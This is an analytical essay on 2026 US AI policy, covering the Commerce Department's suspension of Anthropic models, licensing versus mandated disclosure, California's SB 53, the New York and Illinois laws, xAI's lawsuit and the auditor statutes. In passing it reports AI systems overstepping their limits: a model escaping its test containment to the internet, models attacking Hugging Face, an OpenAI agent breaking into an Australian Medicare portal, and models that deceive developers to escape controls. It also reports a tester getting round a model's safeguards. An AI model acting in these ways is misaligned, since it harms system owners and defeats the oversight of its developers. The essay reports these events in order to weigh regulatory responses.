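On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order expressly did not authorise a mandatory licence.

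Ten days later, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. It restored them on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

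| | Registry proposal, 2023 | Executive order, June 2026 | Order to Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the company submit? | A confidential description of the model | Access to the model, if it chooses | Nothing in advance |
| Who may refuse? | The government, but only over a bad filing | Nobody, on paper | The Commerce Department |
| By what standard? | Complete and honest disclosure | None for release; a classified test decides which models are covered | None published |
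| With what penalty? | De-registration and a ban on use | None in the order | Penalties under export law |

Rozenshtein thinks the government probably used a type of letter that imposes an export licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. It is uncertain whether the law allows this. Export rules clearly fit a model's weights better than they fit a customer abroad typing questions into a service. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also notes that, under those rules, potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it.

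Sacks and Anthropic also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had got round Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow weakness that exposed a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

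If Anthropic and its competitors had already been reporting evasion rates to a common standard, outsiders could have judged whether Fable was unusually easy to misuse. That would have made it harder for Commerce to act on a weak case or for Anthropic to dismiss a strong one. But reports alone would have left the model on sale while the two sides argued, and if Sacks was right about the danger, that delay could have caused harm.

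Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the "worst version" of a licensing regime, because officials acted after release and without agreed thresholds. According to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, when the dispute ended, the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls but defined no criteria for doing so. These are strong objections to what the government did, but they don't show that a law with published standards and a right of appeal would fail in the same way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had himself said that month that the government should have the power to block dangerous models, based on outside assessment and with protection against political favouritism.

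The episode also complicates the argument from irreversible harm. The government had held back models that Anthropic ran on its own service and could withdraw within hours, although some damage done in the meantime might have been permanent. Nobody can withdraw published weights, yet Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework the administration completed in August left out open models.

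### Was it licensing in practice?

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, technology policy specialist Adam Conner supports the claim in his title by pointing to OpenAI as well as Anthropic. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, although it had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given it the "green light" for a broad release. Conner thinks the action against Anthropic made the government's request hard for OpenAI to refuse.

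For these two companies, a release depended on what officials wanted, as it would under a licence. It is less clear whether this had become a general system. An essay in Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a permit scheme with no plausible basis in statute. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) faults the June order for leaving its framework voluntary. The administration had still not published that framework by October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal website Lawfare, reported that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

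A duty on companies to disclose would not have answered those questions, because the government held the missing information. O'Reilly's plan places no such duty on regulators. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, provided that officials disclose them and courts can review them. Disclosure alone would also have allowed GPT-5.6 to launch openly on 26 June, and officials would have had a report to read but no twelve-day period in which to act.

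### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI's pause was voluntary and much narrower than the one the letter's signatories wanted. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. It was the company's second halt in about a month. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI had improved its test security after its models attacked Hugging Face in July, but that those improvements were not enough.

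OpenAI's halt was much closer to stopping a line to repair the brakes than to O'Reilly's pause in 1908. OpenAI had a specific fault to fix, and when training resumed it ran without live internet access. The case shows that a short halt can serve a practical safety purpose. It is weaker evidence for a six-month halt across the industry, because one company chose when to stop and when it had done enough. The earlier repairs failed, which is also a reason to doubt that a company should be the only judge of when it has done enough.

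Frase's public ledger of incidents, which O'Reilly supported, could have warned other developers to check their own containment after the July attack, but it could not have made OpenAI stop. A licence that applied only to releases could not have done so either, because the model escaped during research. Only a licence for development, of the kind Anderljung and colleagues had considered, would have given an outside authority a say at that stage.

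OpenAI held back a finished model as well, delaying GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). A disclosure law could have made OpenAI publish the results behind that judgement, so that outsiders could see what standard it had applied, but without a licensing authority OpenAI would still have set that standard itself.

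The same day, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This requirement would amount to a licence if an outside authority could reject the documentation, because training would then need that authority's permission. If only OpenAI could reject it, the company would be approving its own work.

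## Objections to mandated disclosure, and the laws passed since

Supporters of licensing thought O'Reilly was asking too little of AI companies. Others thought that even a duty to report was too much, and some of them started from the same premise as his essay, "You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand."

### Ignorance as a reason to do nothing

The bluntest version is *We can't regulate if we don't know*, a post by the Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank. It responds to a message from the US president's account calling for new AI laws and oversight, not to O'Reilly. The post argues that planners have to weigh benefits against harms, and that even AI's developers don't know what those will be. It says people can only find out by experimenting, which is what markets are for, and that general laws against killing, libel and incitement still apply. It concludes that officials'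 ignorance is "the exact reason they should be doing absolutely nothing".

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) made a more detailed case in June 2023, in its comments on NTIA's request about AI audits. It argued that "AI" covers too many different technologies for a single law, and compared AI with photography. The law punishes people who secretly film others, but there is no general accountability scheme for cameras. ICLE would have courts adapt existing law to most AI harms case by case, and would add new rules only for new kinds of harm. It also fears that strict transparency rules could in effect outlaw some machine learning, because the systems often produce results that nobody can replicate or easily explain to a reviewer. O'Reilly's operating metrics would largely avoid that problem, since they describe whole systems rather than individual answers.

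Both sides agree that officials know too little to direct the development of AI, but they disagree about whether officials need that knowledge to require reporting. The Adam Smith Institute treats any new rule as planning, whereas O'Reilly sees reporting as the way regulators learn enough to plan. ICLE is closer to O'Reilly than it first appears, because it wanted NTIA to catalogue AI technologies and develop categories that regulators and courts could use, which officials could hardly do well without information from the companies.

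O'Reilly's argument is stronger than the objection, but doesn't fully answer it. People can learn from an experiment only if they see its results, and AI companies keep most of their results private. A badly chosen reporting rule also does less damage than a badly chosen ban. But disclosure still requires some prior knowledge, though less than licensing, because someone has to decide what companies report. The earlier example of two firms with identical safeguards but very different evasion rates shows how easily an uninformed choice can mislead.

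Later events have also weakened the Institute's premise. In its post, the Institute credited AI with little more than writing C-grade school essays. By 2026, developers and governments knew of at least one specific danger, the ability of models to find and exploit weaknesses in software.

### Costs and capture

Reporting has fixed costs, such as lawyers and testers, which take a larger share of a small firm's budget. Guha and colleagues worry that licensing would concentrate the industry. The same concern applies to disclosure, though less strongly, because a firm can keep selling while it prepares its reports. Audits add further costs, and CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, argues that compulsory independent audits would bring inflexible costs without making anyone safer.

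Legislators can exempt small firms, and California's main law on frontier models puts its heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million a year. Exempting small firms largely answers the objection about cost, but it conflicts with O'Reilly's hope of covering much smaller companies too.

In a September 2023 talk, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley warned about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. He argued that established companies in telecoms and medical records had shaped rules to suit themselves, and he suspected that leading AI companies wanted to do the same.

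Even if developers draft the first metrics honestly, O'Reilly's plan could favor some of them over others. A company that runs its model as an online service can log every prompt, while a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot see how most people use them. If the standard required evasion rates based on real use, the company could comply easily and the open developer might be unable to comply at all. An independent standards body could prevent this by letting open developers report laboratory tests instead, but it would have to notice the problem before the metrics became law.

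The companies have since taken different positions on regulation, which doesn't fit a simple story of regulatory capture. OpenAI supported California's 2026 audit laws and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, opposed the same laws because it feared a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. Elon Musk's xAI, a well-funded company, is fighting a disclosure law in court.

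People who are wary of AI regulation don't necessarily oppose disclosure. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, has argued against regulating AI as a technology and prefers rules on particular uses, but he still wants the largest companies to be more transparent.

### Trade secrets and details that help attackers

ICLE warned that a duty to reveal training sources could expose a firm's know-how, and xAI has made this objection central to a lawsuit. xAI argued in its complaint that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. Published safety information could also help people misuse a model. A description of the attempts that got past its filters could serve as instructions, although a report that 2% of flagged attempts got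 through would give an attacker very little.

The two usual remedies are to give sensitive details to the government in confidence, as O'Reilly and his co-authors proposed for their registry, or to black them out of the public version. Either way, the public depends on someone else to check what is missing, so the auditors' independence matters even more.

### Can the government compel companies to speak?

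California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the data used to train any generative AI system available to Californians. The summary must cover twelve topics, including who owns the data, how much there is, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The requirement took effect on 1 January 2026. Three days earlier, xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had sued, arguing that the law was too vague, took the company's trade secrets, and violated the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it.

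The result depends heavily on how strictly the courts examine the law:

- Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, California would have to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
- California wants a more lenient test, on the grounds that the summaries are factual information about a product.

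On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the ruling. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. Someone with a medical question, for example, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. He applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown it was likely to. Further evidence might show that the summaries do little to help consumers.

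xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments on 18 November. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and the duty to disclose remained in force. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues, so the constitutional question could stay open even after a ruling.

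The summaries published so far weaken both sides' arguments. OpenAI's summary sorts its data into broad groups, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data. xAI's is similarly general. Neither seems detailed enough to be useful to a rival or to help a customer choose between the two companies. An illustrator could not use them to find out whether a model was trained on a particular drawing.

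Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a sweeping win for xAI could reach beyond training data and threaten the frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois. The lawyers and campaigners it quotes, who oppose the suit, expect xAI to lose. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* defends mandated disclosure, arguing that governments need room to require accurate and useful facts about commercial products.

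In 2024 the same appeals court ruled for Musk's social media company, X, against part of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The ruling suggests an advantage of O'Reilly's operating metrics, because a count made to an agreed formula is easier to defend as plain fact than a company's account of its views on a controversial subject.

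### What California requires of frontier developers

California adopted a disclosure law after rejecting a stronger bill. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He then set up a working group to design a new policy (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, O'Reilly's co-author on the registry proposal, helped lead the group. The group's work led to SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

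The law, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million.

| What they report | Who must report | Who receives it | When |
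|---|---|---|---|
| A framework for managing catastrophic risks | Large developers | The public | Reviewed every year, with major changes published within 30 days |
| A transparency report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | The public | By the time of release |
| Summaries of catastrophic risks from using models inside the company | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
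| Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | The same office, in confidence | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery |

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish. They must generally explain why, and they must keep the full version for five years. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

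A large developer that fails to report, makes a false statement or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. That maximum is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company it can apply to. Smaller frontier developers also have reporting duties but do not face this penalty.

The law goes beyond disclosure in one respect by making a large company's published promises binding. If a company's framework rules out releasing a model with a certain dangerous ability, releasing one is illegal. But each company writes its own framework, so a cautious developer can end up with stricter legal duties than a careless one.

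Much of this resembles O'Reilly's proposal, including the reliance on existing company practice, but the law does not set the disclosure standard he wanted. Its opening findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but each developer chooses its own risk thresholds and tests. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to follow industry best practice in their transparency reports. The public can read every framework and still be unable to tell which company's model is safer. The computing threshold could also become outdated, and state officials must recommend any changes to the definition of a frontier model by January 2027 and every year after that.

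### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern but sets shorter deadlines and higher fines. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that developers must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and that they can be fined $3 million for repeat violations. New York also requires developers to register. Its regulators can write detailed rules, so they could add a common set of metrics without a new statute, which makes New York's law a better starting point for O'Reilly's standard than California's.

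Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. It was the first state to require such audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*.

Some people who usually distrust regulation support this model. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the free-market American Enterprise Institute's study of the three laws, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is close to O'Reilly's 2023 position and far from the Adam Smith Institute's.

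### The first year, and the Medicare breach

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a long study of SB 53 by Ziosi and twelve others (Ziosi 2026). *Trust but Verify* describes the law as a way out of a dilemma in which acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed. California trusts companies to design their own safeguards and report on them, and gives officials some power to check.

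After a year, Ziosi and colleagues still consider basic questions unsettled, including which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They want California to become better able to evaluate models and to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They also see the law's influence in New York and Illinois, though that is weaker evidence of success than the law's results would be. Cuéllar, one of the study's writers, helped design the approach. He has since joined Anthropic, and one of his co-writers now works for the Californian office that receives the reports. These moves show how few people have the expertise, which makes Gurley's worry harder to dismiss, though they don't prove bias.

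The public cannot yet judge the results, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the Office of Emergency Services will publish its first anonymised summary in 2027 at the earliest.

A clearer test came from outside California in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's November article *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

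SB 53 probably would not have required OpenAI to report the agent's intrusion into somebody else's database, which had minor effects. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, resulting from either a theft of model weights or a loss of control of a model. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The intrusion fits none of the first three, and would fit the fourth only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI.

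Even for a reportable breach, the report would have gone to an office in California. SB 53 lets officials pass reports to the state's legislature and governor, state agencies and the federal government, but it does not mention foreign governments or require anyone to tell the victim. New York's 72-hour deadline would not apply to an incident that did not meet the definition of a reportable one.

The incident supports O'Reilly's general point, since Australia could not investigate a breach it did not know about. It also counts against ICLE's preference for existing law, because courts can act case by case only if victims know they have a claim. But a reporting rule would have helped only if it covered any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems and required the developer to notify the owner. Such a rule would produce many more reports, most of them trivial, and officials would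 need a way to find the serious ones.

### Who checks the reports?

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for recognising independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The register must exist by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

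Newsom's office called the two laws the first of their kind in the nation, but WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with such a framework, after Connecticut and Virginia. These laws mainly set out who may audit. Other laws require the audits themselves, such as a California law, signed the next day, that requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. Illinois requires audits of frontier developers. California has gone further in defining who counts as an auditor, which O'Reilly left open in 2023.

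Two companies have meanwhile voluntarily given outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, from October 2026, announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. It can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

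In some ways these evaluators can do more than the auditors O'Reilly imagined, who would check whether a company's report was true. Someone working inside the company may notice a danger that it never thought to measure. Bank examiners, however, have legal authority, while METR's staff are inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited them. A company that disliked its evaluators' findings could decline to renew the arrangement, and other developers don't have to invite anyone. METR now works with both companies, so it is well placed to compare them, but without a shared standard it would have to decide which of their figures are comparable.
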